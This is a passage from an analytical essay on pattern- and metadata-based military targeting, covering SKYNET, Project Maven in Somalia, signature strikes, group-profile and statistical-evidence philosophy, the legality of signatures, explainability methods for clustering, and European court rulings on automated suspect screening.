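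Martin Robbins replied in the Guardian that the critics had misread an experiment. Gerwitz (2016), in *Bureaucratic Agency*, sums up his reply in three points: the method is a normal way to sift a large dataset for candidates, the candidates are leads for tracking an organisation and unlikely to be targets themselves, and the slides present the programme as an experiment. The final page of the slides supports the last point, since it describes the results as preliminary. The second point is plausible, because an agency that wants a courier to lead it to his employer has a reason to keep him alive.

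The death toll also makes a direct link unlikely, at least for the weaker detector. Popular Science's *Can The NSA's Machines Recognize A Terrorist?* reports that US drones had killed 3,994 people in Pakistan since 2004, so the government was not attacking everyone on a list of 99,000. The magazine adds that outsiders don't know what the NSA did with its results. The agency might have used them in reports that informed strikes, and it might have refined the method or dropped it.

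Ball's view was milder than the most quoted line suggests. He told SC Magazine that random forests are a good algorithm, but that the NSA's training data were insufficient and unrepresentative and its validation inadequate. The slides support that criticism, regardless of what the NSA did next.

Just Security takes a middle position, that SKYNET is unlikely to have chosen targets alone and that such analysis was more likely one of several sources available to analysts and commanders. On this view, as on the institutional one, a score is legally much like an informant's tip, and the important questions are how much weight people give it and what else they check. The slides don't answer those questions, so although they are good evidence of how the NSA measured its errors, they are poor evidence that those errors killed anybody.

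Gerwitz worries that the argument about random forests distracts from the government's decisions. Blaming a poorly trained model implies that a better model would solve the problem, and that nobody needs to ask whether the killings were justified. This is the institutional view again, and the arithmetic partly supports it. Even if false alarms fell tenfold, from 4,400 to 440, somebody would still have to decide what an agency may do to the people wrongly flagged.

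### Compared with human judgement

Defenders of behavioural targeting ask, fairly, whether people working without the software would do better. Comparing false alarm rates alone would be misleading, because analysts do not usually start with a whole country. Suppose informants refer 200 people to an analyst, and 50 of them are couriers. The analyst recognises 40 of the 50 and wrongly suspects 2% of the other 150, or three people. That false alarm rate is 250 times SKYNET's best, but 93% of the analyst's list is right, because someone already had a reason to suspect those 200 people. The software can score people whom no informant has mentioned, but the base rate of couriers among the people it scores is very low.

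A fair test would give the same cases to analysts with and without scores, then establish the truth from evidence neither group had used. Records of civilian deaths are a poor substitute because they include bystanders killed in attacks on the right person and depend heavily on who is counting. The Intercept (2020) reported that US Africa Command admitted to only two civilian casualties from hundreds of air strikes and raids in Somalia over more than a decade. Yet the command's internal documents tracked reports of at least 18 civilians killed or wounded in American and allied attacks in the first half of 2019 alone. Airwars, on its page *US Forces in Somalia*, puts civilian deaths since 2007 at 91 to 167.

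The two casualties the command did admit were a woman and a child, killed near El Buur in April 2018. According to the Pulitzer Center (2023), a Pentagon investigation acknowledged their deaths but found that those involved had followed standard procedures. An audit that checked only for broken rules would not have counted this strike as an error.

Shabibi (2026), in *Maven's dawn*, an Airwars analysis published in November 2026, attempts to compare targeting before and after the military introduced AI, also in Somalia. The analysis examines the arrival of Project Maven's video-analysis software at an air base there in December 2017, a date taken from Katrina Manson's book about the programme. Shabibi also published it in The Intercept as *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose*. Bot Mutiny's *Project Maven Somalia Civilian Deaths Rose, Airwars Data* (2026) summarises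 the figures, from which deaths per strike can be calculated.

| | Two years before Maven | Two years after |
|---|---|---|
| Alleged US strikes | 64 | 153 |
| Civilians killed, at least | 25 | 79 |
| Deaths per strike | 0.39 | 0.52 |
| Strikes with reported civilian harm | roughly 1 in 7 | more than 1 in 5 |

Most of the increase in deaths came from the United States carrying out more strikes. At the earlier rate of 0.39 deaths per strike, 153 strikes would have killed about 60 civilians. The larger number of strikes therefore accounts for 35 of the 54 additional deaths, and the higher death rate per strike accounts for the other 19. The share of strikes that harmed civilians rose from about nine in 64 to about 31 in 153. If the underlying risk had stayed the same, chance would produce a difference at least that large roughly one time in four, so this is only weak evidence that each strike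 became more dangerous.

Maven's part in either change is even harder to determine. Shabibi acknowledges that the Pentagon rarely discloses which strikes used AI, although Manson's book revealed Maven's role in a 2019 attack near the Syrian village of Barisha. The rules also changed. The March 2017 exemption for parts of Somalia relaxed a requirement of near certainty that the target was present and that no civilians would be harmed, and the Trump administration let officers lower in the chain of command approve strikes. The exemption came several months before Maven arrived, so the "before" period includes some strikes under the looser rules. More strikes would be consistent with Maven's aim of finding targets faster, but looser rules would also increase the number of strikes.

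Maven was also a different kind of software from SKYNET. According to Shabibi, the programme included analysis of patterns of life and combined data from several kinds of sensor, but the models sent to war zones used computer vision to detect objects in drone footage, which is a supervised task. Manson reports that the first models detected objects with less than 30% accuracy, and at times less than 10%, in unfamiliar terrain and uncertain conditions, though these figures are not specific to Somalia. Failing to recognise a truck is a different error from mistaking a reporter for a courier, so the Somali figures cannot be used to estimate the missing error rate for behavioural scores.

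Palantir, which supplies Maven's main software platform, told Airwars and The Intercept that its technology is critical to protecting civilians in war. The Somali record supports Shabibi's narrower conclusion that there is no evidence Maven reduced harm or made targeting more accurate. The record cannot establish that Maven caused the additional deaths.

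## What is lost when behaviour is read without context?

An army could know its error rate exactly and still know very little about any one person on its list. Suppose a program flags 100 phones in a valley, and careful checks show that 30 belong to fighters. That would be a far better statistic than anyone has for SKYNET, and a commander could use it to predict how many people an attack on the whole list would kill by mistake. But the figure is the same for all 100 people. Amina, who is on the list, is either a fighter or a nurse. To find out which, someone would have to know why she made her calls and journeys, which her phone records don't include.

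### Killing by pattern

Armed forces can choose targets by pattern without machine learning. The United States did so for years in signature strikes, as distinct from personality strikes, which target someone whose name the attacker knows. The blog Geographical Imaginations (2012), drawing on New York Times reporting, traces the practice to early 2008, when President George W. Bush relaxed the rules for Pakistan's border region. Until then, commanders had to confirm a suspected militant leader's identity before attacking. Afterwards they could strike a convoy that looked like one carrying al-Qaeda or Taliban leaders on the run, if they judged the risk to civilians to be low.

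President Obama was uneasy when he first heard about signature strikes. The CIA's deputy director told him that the agency could see many military-age men associated with terrorist activity but did not necessarily know who they were. According to the journalist Daniel Klaidman, Obama replied, "That's not good enough for me." He still let the strikes continue in Pakistan, and in April 2012 he approved them for Yemen, as Common Dreams (2012) reported. By then they were the usual kind of strike. In Opinio Juris' *New Article on the Legality of Signature Strikes* (2012), the legal scholar Kevin Jon Heller cites a Reuters report that only 8% of the 500 "militants" killed by drones between 2008 and 2010 were senior enough for the United States to have known their identities beforehand.

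The government did not publish its signatures. ProPublica's *How Does the U.S. Mark Unidentified Men in Pakistan and Yemen* collected what officials, mostly anonymous, had told reporters about them. For Pakistan, the reported signatures included:

- assembling a car bomb, possessing explosives or training at a camp
- travelling in or out of a known al-Qaeda compound
- "consorting with known militants"
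- getting into a pickup truck with other armed men and heading for the Afghan border
- being "a male between the ages of 20 and 40", in the words of Cameron Munter, a former US ambassador to Pakistan

The rules for Yemen were reportedly stricter, and required a clear sign of an al-Qaeda leader or of a plot against Americans.

Some of these signatures need much more interpretation than others. Someone assembling a car bomb is preparing an attack, but someone who spends time with militants may be fighting alongside them or writing about them. Munter's definition describes no conduct. Officials told reporters that such strikes followed days of surveillance, so the evidence may often have been better than these short descriptions suggest.

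A similar shortcut affected the count of the dead. Opinio Juris' *Signature Strikes* (2012) quotes a New York Times report that the Obama administration in effect counted all military-age males in a strike zone as combatants, unless explicit intelligence proved them innocent after their deaths. The rule applied to counting the dead rather than choosing targets, but it meant that a trader who died beside fighters would normally be recorded as a fighter. The treaty rule on doubt requires the opposite presumption, that a person of uncertain status is a civilian.

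Watching people for longer does not necessarily supply the missing context. In 2010 a drone crew in Nevada followed three vehicles along a mountain road in Afghanistan's Uruzgan province for three hours. The crew did not know the reason for the journey and assumed one. Geographical Imaginations, using the US military's own investigation, describes how they interpreted each observation as a sign of danger. They called the vehicles a "convoy", took cylindrical objects for rifles, described adolescents as "military-aged males" and treated praying as a sign of the Taliban. Helicopters then attacked and killed at least 23 people. The crew realised only when the smoke cleared that the victims were civilians, including women and children.

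Even a strike on a named man can go wrong in this way. In September 2010 American-led forces bombed a convoy in Takhar province, intending to kill Muhammad Amin, a Taliban deputy governor. Kate Clark of the Afghanistan Analysts Network concluded that they had killed Zabet Amanullah, a parliamentary candidate's election agent, along with nine campaign workers. Special forces had tracked phones and used them to map a social network. "We were not tracking the names," Clark's source told her, "we were targeting the telephones." The NATO-led command insisted that it had hit the right man.

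### A meeting outside a mosque

On 29 August 2012, four months after Obama approved signature strikes in Yemen, an American drone killed two relatives of Faisal bin Ali Jaber, a Yemeni engineer. The family had gathered for the wedding of his eldest son. E-International Relations' *Death by Data* recounts what happened. Faisal's brother-in-law Salem, an imam in the village of Khashamir, had preached so strongly against al-Qaeda that the family feared reprisals. Shortly afterwards, three young men arrived and demanded to speak to him. Salem agreed to meet them in the open, outside the mosque, where he thought it would be safest. He took Faisal's nephew Waleed, one of the village's two policemen, for protection. Within minutes the drone killed all five men.

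From the air, this was a meeting of five men. If the visitors did belong to al-Qaeda, a record of contacts would have linked Salem to the group, even though he was meeting them because he had denounced it.

The United States has never explained the strike, and *Death by Data* can only infer that it was "likely" a signature strike. If the three visitors were fighters, attacking them might have been lawful, provided the attackers took feasible care to spare the other two men. Faisal asked why nobody had stopped the visitors at a checkpoint less than a kilometre from the village, or fired while they were alone. Anyone in Khashamir could have explained who Salem was, so someone on the ground could easily have obtained the missing context.

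US officials knew shortly after the strike that Salem and Waleed were civilians. In 2014 a Yemeni security official offered the family $100,000 in cash, which he said came from the United States, but he refused to put that in writing. Faisal sued for an apology and a declaration that the strike was unlawful, but not for money. An American appeals court ruled in 2017 that the case raised a "political question" it could not decide. In March 2019 a German court partly sided with him in a case about the American air base at Ramstein, but a higher court overturned that ruling in 2020.

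### Passengers on a boat

Since September 2025, US forces have been attacking boats in the Caribbean and the eastern Pacific that they say carry drugs. CBS News' *U.S. military destroys alleged drug boat in Pacific Ocean, killing 5 people* reports at least 240 deaths in over 70 strikes as of late October 2026. Ceder (2026), in *US kills 6 in alleged drug boat strike as legal concerns persist*, reports another strike on 30 November.

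Several accounts of the campaign describe attacks on people whom the military had not identified. Representative Sara Jacobs said after a classified briefing that officials do not need to identify the people aboard, only to prove a connection to a listed gang. The Week's *Pentagon unable to name boat strike casualties* quotes her as saying that the connection could be "as much as three hops away". If a hop means one step of contact chaining, three hops could include hundreds of thousands of people. But Southern Command, the US military headquarters for the region, says that everyone killed was an affiliated member of a designated terrorist organisation who was transporting illicit material.

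The first boat carried 11 people, which drug-trafficking experts thought was far too many for a smuggling run. The Intercept's *Top Pentagon Official Admits Boat Strike May Have Killed Victims* (2026) reports that a rear admiral was asked in a classified briefing whether some of them might have been victims of human trafficking, and answered, "They could be." Later briefings described one person aboard as a member of a designated group and the other ten as "affiliates". Two officials who heard this had the impression that someone might count as an affiliate after little more than a conversation with a member.

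Between September 2024 and early October 2025 the US Coast Guard stopped 212 boats that it suspected of carrying drugs towards the United States, and 41 of them, or 19%, had no contraband. This is some evidence of how well officials can judge a boat from a distance, though the intelligence behind the air strikes may be better. Even a correct finding that a boat carries cocaine would not show what each person on board was doing.

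None of these accounts describes machine learning. Admiral Frank Bradley, who commanded the first strike, told senators that the campaign built on 25 years of "persona targeting" and confirmed that the NSA was heavily involved. Officials in the campaign therefore judged people by their connections, whether or not they used an algorithm.

The boat strike campaign also has a different legal basis. Human Rights Watch (2025) argues that human rights law, not the law of armed conflict, governs the strikes. *The U.S. Has Killed 227 Civilians in Boat Strikes* (Turse, 2026) describes a secret Justice Department opinion that treats the drugs as the lawful target because they raise money for cartels with which the administration says it is at war. Under that theory, the government can justify a strike without first establishing who the passengers are.

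### One trace, five lives

In the valley described at the start of this section, each of the 100 flagged phones is carried to a market town near the front line at least three times a month. Before each trip it calls a number that a local commander uses, and it is off overnight. Phone records can pick out this pattern, but they cannot separate the at least five kinds of people who could produce it.

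| Person | Reason for the trips and calls | What would show it |
|---|---|---|
| Journalist | Interviews the commander | Published articles, an editor who assigned them |
| Aid worker | Asks for safe passage and runs a clinic | Clinic records, what the calls were about |
| Trader | Sells diesel and pays the commander's road toll | The cargo, receipts |
| Relative | Visits her mother; the commander is her brother | Family ties, known to any neighbour |
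| Fighter | Collects orders and ammunition | The load, the orders, what he does next |

Amina is the aid worker. Metadata lacks almost everything in the last column. *Death by Data* makes the same point about Ahmad Zaidan, the journalist with the high SKYNET score, whose records could not show whether he was meeting fighters to join them or to interview them.

More metadata would sometimes help, because a journalist also calls a newsroom and an aid worker calls a warehouse. But an analyst can use those calls only after finding out whose numbers they are, which usually takes a source outside the phone network. People also have more than one role. The commander's sister may visit her mother and carry ammunition on the same trip, and a trader may be only a trader until the day he agrees to drive fighters to an ambush.

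### True of the group, true of the member

The philosopher Anton Vedder drew a distinction in the 1990s that helps explain what is wrong with applying the 30% to Amina. Writing about data mining and privacy, he worried that organisations would judge people by the characteristics of groups instead of their own. He called a group profile distributive if it is true of every member, and non-distributive if it is true of the group as a whole but not of each person in it.

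Suppose the valley's 100 people are 30 fighters, 25 traders, 20 relatives, 15 aid workers and 10 journalists. "They go to the market town at least three times a month" is a distributive profile, and anyone can check it against Amina's own records. "They are 30% fighters" is non-distributive. It is exactly true of the group but not of any member, since each person either is a fighter or is not.

Amina also belongs to other groups. Perhaps 20 of the 100 phones spend most other nights near the city hospital, and only one of those 20 belongs to a fighter. Her chance of being a fighter is then 30% if the analyst uses the group of 100 and 5% if the analyst uses the group of 20. Both figures are correct. Philosophers call this the reference class problem. Using the narrower group seems sensible, and here it helps her, but each further detail leaves fewer people to count, until the group contains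 only Amina and there is no rate to apply.

Insurers routinely use non-distributive profiles, and few people think this is monstrous. Even careful young drivers pay more because young drivers as a group have more accidents. An insurer can divide the expected cost among the group, but an army deciding whom to attack has to treat each person entirely as a fighter or entirely as a civilian. If 30 of the 100 people who fit a profile are fighters and the army treats all 100 as fighters, it is wrong about the other 70.

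With a higher rate, fewer people would be wronged, but the kind of evidence would be the same. If 95 of the hundred were fighters, Amina might still be one of the other five, and the figure would not be based on anything that distinguished her from the 95.

### Evidence about one person

Courts face a similar difficulty, and philosophers have tried to say what evidence about a group lacks. Judith Thomson, in *Liability and Individualized Evidence* (1986), imagined a woman whom a weaving taxi forces off the road at night. She sees only that it is a taxi. Of the taxis on the road that night, six in ten belonged to Red Cab and four to Green Cab. Most people feel that this is not enough to hold Red Cab responsible, even though it appears to meet a standard of "more likely than not". They would feel differently about a witness who said that the taxi looked red, even if witnesses are often wrong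 about colours in the dark.

Thomson's explanation is that the witness's evidence has the right causal connection to the accident. If the taxi was red, its colour helps explain why the witness says it was. The company's share of the taxis has no such connection to the accident. She called evidence that has this connection "individualised".

In *Statistical Evidence, Sensitivity, and the Legal Value of Knowledge* (2012), David Enoch, Levi Spectre and Talia Fisher ask whether evidence is sensitive to the truth, meaning that it would have been different if the accusation were false. A standard example in this debate is a stadium where 990 of 1,000 spectators got in without paying, so any given spectator is 99% likely to be a gatecrasher. This head count is not sensitive to whether a particular spectator paid, because if he had bought a ticket, it would have been practically the same, with 989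 gatecrashers instead of 990. A guard's report that she saw him climb the fence is sensitive, because she would probably not have said so if he had paid.

They then argue that courts should care about this mainly because of incentives. If a court will punish a spectator based on the head count, buying a ticket does not protect him, so the law gives him no reason to buy one. The argument also applies to war, perhaps more strongly. Civilians keep their protection by staying out of the fighting. If an army attacks people because of a trace they would leave whether or not they fought, Amina cannot make herself safer by refusing to fight.

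The best-known reply, developed by Frederick Schauer in *Profiles, Probabilities and Stereotypes* (2003), is that all evidence is in some sense statistical. We believe the guard because people in her position are usually right, which is also a fact about a group. If guards are right 80% of the time, a court that trusts her and rejects a 99% head count will make more mistakes. A defender of behavioural targeting could say the same about informants, who have grudges and sometimes sell names. An army that relied on informants instead of a reliable score might kill more nurses.

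This reply succeeds against anyone who wants evidence free of probability, because there is none. But it does not remove the difference that Enoch, Spectre and Fisher identify, or make the valley's phone records as good as the guard's evidence. The records describe what Amina herself did, so they are more than a head count, but her clinic would produce the same trace as fighting would. Pattern evidence becomes useful when civilian life would rarely produce the same pattern, and an analyst can estimate how rarely.

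| New fact about the 100 people | Fighters it fits | Others it fits | Share of these who are fighters |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30 of 30 | 70 of 70 | 30% |
| Phone was off during three night ambushes | 27 of 30 | 60 of 70 | 31% |
| Drone video shows the person unloading what look like mortar tubes | 24 of 30 | 1 of 70 | 96% |

A silent phone is almost no evidence that someone is a fighter, even though it sounds incriminating and fits nine fighters in ten. The valley has no electricity at night, and most people switch off their phones. The video fits fewer of the fighters but is far better evidence. It wrongly matches only one person, a trader unloading irrigation pipe, so someone should still double-check its matches.

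### Which patterns can make a person a target

The law of armed conflict allows an attacker to target people based on their function or conduct, without knowing their names. A soldier at a front line can shoot at strangers in enemy uniform without violating the principle of distinction. Under the ICRC's guidance, a member of an armed group is targetable if he has a continuous combat function, meaning that his lasting role is to take part in the fighting. A pattern of behaviour can overcome the presumption of civilian status if it shows that role, or shows a civilian taking a direct part in the fighting at the time.

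The best legal argument for signature strikes is that some behaviour is itself part of the hostilities, not just correlated with taking part in them. When armed men load heavy weapons into trucks and drive towards the fighting, they are already carrying out the operation, and the ICRC's guidance treats travelling to carry out a specific attack as part of the attack. The forces striking them need to identify the behaviour correctly, but they do not need to infer from it what kind of people the men are.

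Heller accepts that argument for some signatures and rejects it for others. His article *'One Hell of a Killing Machine'* (Heller, 2013) was among the first to examine the legality of these strikes in detail. In a lecture summarised by the UCLA International Institute (2013), he said a strike must pass two tests. The behaviour must be of a kind that makes a person targetable, and the attacker must have enough evidence that this person was engaged in it. He then sorted some of the signatures the United States reportedly used.

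| Signature | Heller's view |
|---|---|
| Transporting weapons | Lawful, but simply being armed is not enough, since nearly all men in Yemen are |
| Being at a known al-Qaeda compound | Lawful, but a mainly civilian compound is a target only while in military use |
| Facilitating terrorism | Depends. Guiding an armed group or supplying ammunition during fighting counts; recruiting, financing, feeding or housing fighters does not |
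| Being a military-age male where terrorists are active | Never lawful |
| Consorting with known militants | Never lawful |
| Travelling in trucks as a group of armed men in an area al-Qaeda controls | Never lawful |

The men American officials described as armed and driving towards the Afghan border fall between the first and last rows. Their direction counts against them, but in a region where men routinely carry rifles, an attacker would still need to rule out a wedding party or a trader's guards, for instance by seeing heavier weapons or following the trucks from a training camp.

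Judged against the table, metadata is a weak basis for targeting. Phone records are good evidence of who is in contact with whom, but contact with militants is among the signatures that Heller thinks can never be enough. The records cannot show that a truck contains weapons. They may place a phone at a compound, if the tower data are precise enough, but they cannot show who was carrying it. Choo, in *Unmasking the ‘Admixture’ War Paradigm*, similarly thinks that treating "suspected gathering" as a sign of a combat function stretches the principle of distinction to an indefensible point.

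Unsupervised methods have a further problem with Heller's first test. If an analyst knows only that the people in a cluster have similar phone habits, a lawyer has no conduct to assess. The analyst might then investigate those people and discover that they all carry ammunition to the front. That discovery could justify an attack, but the cluster would only have helped the analyst decide whom to investigate.

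Heller's second test is hard to apply because, as he noted, international law sets no agreed level of certainty and the United States kept both its signatures and its evidence secret. He also saw a practical difficulty, since confirming that someone belongs to an armed group requires an agency to follow that person over time, using intercepted calls and human sources. Signature strikes have mostly killed low- and middle-level militants, who seldom justify that much work, and the strikes were often in parts of Pakistan and Yemen where the United States was unlikely to have such intelligence.

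The standard is even higher outside an armed conflict. Heller concluded that human rights law would forbid most of the signature strikes that the law of armed conflict allows. If Human Rights Watch is right about which law applies at sea, even proof that everyone on a boat belonged to a cartel would not justify killing them.

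## Can anyone give reasons for a target found this way?

If an army killed Amina and her family asked why, an officer could give several explanations, each answering a different question. The officer could say that her phone record was closer to the middle of group four than to the middle of any other group, that two witnesses saw her unloading mortar shells, or that the law allowed the army to attack her because she had a lasting role in an armed group's fighting.

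| Explanation of | Question | What a cluster label alone provides |
|---|---|---|
| The calculation | How did the program reach its output? | Her features were nearest to the centre of group four |
| The evidence | What supports the claim that this person is a fighter? | Nothing. The program made no such claim |
| The justification | Why would that claim, if true, permit an attack? | Nothing |

Much of the writing on explainable software is about the calculation. In *Accountability of AI Under the Law*, Doshi-Velez, Kortz and colleagues (2017) say that a useful explanation answers at least one of three questions: what the main factors were, whether changing one of them would have changed the decision, and why two similar cases came out differently. A clustering program can provide all three answers for Amina. Her night calls and SIM card changes were the main factors. With fewer SIM changes,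 she would have been in another group. A colleague works the same shifts but is in another group because the colleague changes her SIM card less often.

Those answers would help a great deal in the cases Doshi-Velez and colleagues mostly discuss, such as a refused loan. Everyone knows the bank is trying to predict repayment, so "your income was too low" is recognisably a reason. But nobody can tell what "you changed your SIM card four times" is a reason for until someone says what group four is supposed to be.

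### Explaining one phone user

The main technical methods are easiest to compare on a single case. In this invented example, k-means has grouped phone users by three features, without labels. Group four is again called the "courier group", based on three known couriers. Amina changes SIM cards to get cheaper rates.

| Feature | Amina | Centre of group two | Centre of group four | Typical spread |
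|---|---|---|---|---|
| SIM changes in six months | 4 | 1 | 5 | 2 |
| Share of calls at night | 70% | 40% | 60% | 20 points |
| Trips out of the city per month | 2 | 2 | 6 | 4 |

When each feature is divided by its spread, Amina's squared distance from the centre of group four is 1.5, and her squared distance from the centre of group two is 4.5. All other groups are further away.

**Centres and typical members.** The simplest method is to describe the group's average member, who changes SIM cards five times, makes 60% of calls at night and leaves the city six times a month. An analyst could also pull up the records of a few people close to that average. Both give a quick picture of the group but explain poorly why Amina is in it, since she hardly travels. In *From Clustering to Cluster Explanations via Neural Networks*, Kauffmann, Esders and colleagues (2019) make the general point that looking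 at typical members does not show which features made them typical.

Some newer detectors have typical examples built in. *ProtoX-AD* (2026) presents one for time series that shows an analyst which example a flagged series most resembled. Under the paper's criteria, such a model is trustworthy if it performs as well as a comparable opaque model and gives similar explanations for similar inputs. A detector could meet both criteria and still match Amina with a courier because both like cheap phone rates.

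**Small decision trees.** Another method replaces the distances with a few yes-or-no questions. Here it is nearly enough to ask whether the phone had three or more SIM changes. Dasgupta, Moshkovitz and colleagues (2020), in *Explainable k-Means and k-Medians Clustering*, studied trees with exactly one end point for each of the $k$ groups. Such a tree needs at most $k-1$ features to explain anyone's place, so with six groups an analyst reads at most five thresholds, even if the data contain 1,442 features.

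The price is looser groups. For two groups, Dasgupta and colleagues proved that a single threshold can always keep the sum of squared distances within four times that of the best k-means grouping. With more groups, their guarantee weakens in proportion to $k^2$, which *Almost Tight Approximation Algorithms for Explainable Clustering* (2021) improved to roughly $k \log k$. The guarantee is much better for k-medians, a related method that adds up plain distances. *The Price of Explainability for Clustering* (2023) proved that the expected cost there is at most

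$$1 + \left(1 + \tfrac{1}{2} + \tfrac{1}{3} + \dots + \tfrac{1}{k-1}\right)$$

times that of the grouping the tree imitates, or about 3.3 times for six groups. These are worst cases, and where the groups are compact a small tree may misplace very few people. But an obvious shortcut, running k-means and then training an ordinary decision tree to reproduce its groups, has no such guarantee. Dasgupta and colleagues built an example in which the cost of the result is unlimited.

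It also matters whether the agency uses the tree to sort people or only to explain groups it made another way. Amina's neighbour has two SIM changes, makes 80% of his calls at night and leaves the city six times a month. K-means puts him in group four, but the tree puts him in group two. If the agency flagged him with k-means, the tree cannot explain why. If it had sorted people with the tree instead, the tree would truly explain everyone's group, and he would not be on the list.

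**Attribution.** A third approach divides the result among the features. For Amina, the arithmetic is exact:

| Feature | Squared distance from group two | Squared distance from group four | Pull towards group four |
|---|---|---|---|
| SIM changes | 2.25 | 0.25 | +2 |
| Night calls | 2.25 | 0.25 | +2 |
| Trips | 0 | 1 | −1 |
| Total | 4.5 | 1.5 | +3 |

Amina's SIM changes and night calls put her in group four, and her lack of travel counts against that placement. Kauffmann and colleagues extended this idea to more complicated versions of k-means by rewriting the clustering as an equivalent neural network and tracing its output back to the features. In their version, a person belongs to a group only if every rival group fits worse. The reasons therefore depend on which rival group is used for comparison, and a comparison with group five might make Amina's trips the main factor.

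An anomaly score can be split in the same way. Amina's distance of 1.9 from the average user, calculated earlier from four features, has a square of 3.44. Her night calls account for 3.06 of that, or 89%. This accurately explains why she is unusual, but the same explanation would be just as accurate for any other night nurse.

**Counterfactuals.** The last method looks for a small change that would have led to a different result. Vardakas, Pitoura and colleagues (2025), in *Counterfactual Explanations for k-means and Gaussian Clustering*, give a formula for the nearest point on the boundary between two groups:

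$$z = y - \frac{y \cdot v - c}{|v|^2}\,v$$

Here $y$ is Amina's row with each feature divided by its spread, $v$ is the centre of group four minus the centre of group two, and $c$ is the value that $y \cdot v$ would take on the boundary. With $y \cdot v = 8$, $c = 6.5$ and $|v|^2 = 6$, each feature moves by a quarter of the gap between the two centres in that feature. An analyst can also hold some features fixed and use the same method on the rest.

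| What may change | What would take Amina to the boundary |
|---|---|
| All three features | One fewer SIM change, 65% of calls at night, one fewer trip |
| SIM changes only | 1.5 fewer, so in practice two fewer |
| Night calls only | 40% of calls at night |
| Trips only | Impossible. She would need to make minus four trips |

The statement "With two fewer SIM changes this person would not be flagged" is therefore true, and so is the one about night calls. Somebody chooses which one to report by choosing which features may change. Vardakas and colleagues introduce this kind of explanation with Alice, who is refused a loan and wants to know what to change before she applies again. Amina can't use an explanation this way, because nobody tells her she is on a list. A fighter who learned about the SIM changes would know how to get off the list.

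### Faithful and stable

Anyone can check these explanations by hand when there are only three features, but researchers have to test them for larger systems. *Knowing What You Cannot Explain* (2025) defines faithfulness as how accurately an explanation captures what the model does, and stability as how similar explanations stay when the input, the training data or the settings change. It warns that unstable explanations let someone choose whichever one suits their interests. An army defending a strike would have a reason to do this.

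In *Does Explainability Survive Data Drift?*, Ozechi (2026) tested explanations of an isolation forest, an unsupervised detector that uses random splits to separate unusual cases. The data were card transactions with 376 features. For each transaction, an attribution method ranked the features by how much they had helped to isolate it. Ozechi then replaced the highest-ranked features with typical values and measured the change in the anomaly score. This changed the score 12 to 24 times as much as replacing random features did, so the method did find features that affected the score.

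The five highest-ranked features carried less than a fifth of the total weight, and replacing all five changed the score by only about 3% on average. The detector based its decision on the equivalent of more than 200 features. An officer who read the top five to Amina's family would be telling the truth but leaving out most of the calculation.

As spending patterns changed over four later periods, the explanations became 3.5% to 10.7% less faithful, depending on the model. After retraining, explanations from the old model were only 72% to 77% as faithful to the new one as fresh explanations were. Ozechi concludes that an explanation is specific to the model that produced it. An investigator who wants to know why an army flagged Amina in March therefore needs the software and data as they were in March. The experiment covered one dataset and one kind of detector, so the percentages may not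 apply to phone records.

Other recent results vary with the method and the task. *PROVEX* (2025) does well at explaining alerts about possible computer intrusions by picking out the links between programs and files that caused them. Removing those links lowered the model's estimated probability by 0.82 on a scale from 0 to 1, and keeping only those links gave an estimate within 0.15 of the original. By contrast, *Causal Explanations of Process Monitor Predictions* (2026) found that LIME, a popular method that varies an input slightly and observes how the output changes, had poor stability, and that its stability depended heavily on the kind of classifier. Those classifiers were supervised, but LIME relies on a random set of variations, which would be a concern with any model.

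Giving reasons is also difficult when no single feature is unusual. Making few calls and travelling a lot are each common, but the combination may be rare. *Witnesses Explain Anomalies* (2026) created anomalies of this kind in artificial data and found that a detector that scored each feature separately did hardly better than chance. A faithful explanation would have to include the whole combination, and the more features it includes, the less it resembles a reason that anyone could dispute.

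Counterfactuals for clusters have their own weaknesses. In *Counterfactuals for Feature-Weighted Clustering*, Fawley and Cordeiro de Amorim (2026) tested the boundary method on ten datasets. In 19% of 26.3 million trials, the suggested change did not put the person or object in the intended group. This happens because the boundary between two groups can lie inside a third. If three groups are centred on villages at kilometres 0, 10 and 20, the halfway point between the outer two is the middle of the second village. Their own method avoids the error by considering all the boundaries at once. However, the counterfactuals with the smallest overall change altered at least 99% of the features on average in the five main datasets, much as the smallest change for Amina altered all three. The method can look for an explanation that changes fewer features, but those features then have to change more.

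### Right about what?

None of these tests shows that a group means what its name suggests. One dataset used by Fawley and Cordeiro de Amorim describes 440 customers of a wholesaler by their yearly spending in six categories. The researchers looked for three groups because the customers came from three regions. The ordinary k-means groups scored 0.03 for agreement with the regions, on a scale where 0 is what chance would give and 1 is perfect agreement. Yet the new method could identify, correctly every time, what change in spending would have moved a customer to another group.

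The groups could still be useful if they reflect something other than region, such as the difference between a café and a supermarket. But the explanations describe only the boundaries that the program drew, so they were just as valid as they would have been if the groups had matched the regions perfectly.

Supervised learning makes errors easier to investigate because the training labels show what the model was meant to find, even if some of them are wrong. When a classifier trained on couriers flags a journalist, as SKYNET's apparently flagged Ahmad Zaidan, an investigator can identify the mistake and look for its cause. *PROVEX* likewise had a known attack to compare its explanations with.

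K-means correctly assigns Amina to group four, since she is nearer to it than to group two. The error is in the name "courier group", or in the decision to treat everyone in the group as a courier, and searching the software would reveal neither. An army with outside evidence, such as a captured payroll, can test the name. Without such evidence, a better explanation of the calculation will not help, because there is no agreed answer to check the group against.

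### What two courts demanded

European courts have ruled on what authorities must be able to explain when software picks out suspects. EU law lets national units compare airline passengers' booking data with criteria thought to indicate terrorism or serious crime. A Belgian human rights group challenged this mass screening, and the Court of Justice of the European Union upheld the system but read the rules narrowly (*Judgment of the Court in Case C-817/19*, 2022).

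The authorities must fix the criteria in advance. They may not use self-learning systems that can change the criteria, or the weight given to each, "without human intervention or review". The criteria must target people who might reasonably be suspected, and must take account of evidence both for and against a passenger. Because the system had produced a fairly substantial number of false positives in 2018 and 2019, staff must check each match individually by non-automated means. A passenger must be able to understand the criteria and the program well enough to decide whether to go to court. The reviewing court must be able to examine all the grounds and evidence, and so must the passenger, except where state security is at risk.

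The ruling does not clearly forbid every use of clustering. An official might run k-means once, study the groups and write a fixed rule based on them. The legal scholar Janneke Gerards, in Verfassungsblog's *Machine learning and profiling in the PNR system* (2023), calls the passage on self-learning systems ambiguous and reads it as allowing machine learning to set criteria only under very strict conditions. She also quotes the court's worry that with opaque software "it might be impossible to understand the reason" for a match. A rule copied from group four would be easy to understand, but the official would still have to show that it picks out people who might reasonably be suspected, and their membership of the group would not be enough to show this.

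Germany's highest court ruled on a related question in February 2023. The states of Hesse and Hamburg had passed laws that let police link their databases and analyse them automatically. Hesse used software from the American company Palantir in about 14,000 cases a year, about 12,000 of them under a power to act early to prevent serious crimes. The court struck down that power in both states because it let police start an analysis without an identifiable danger.

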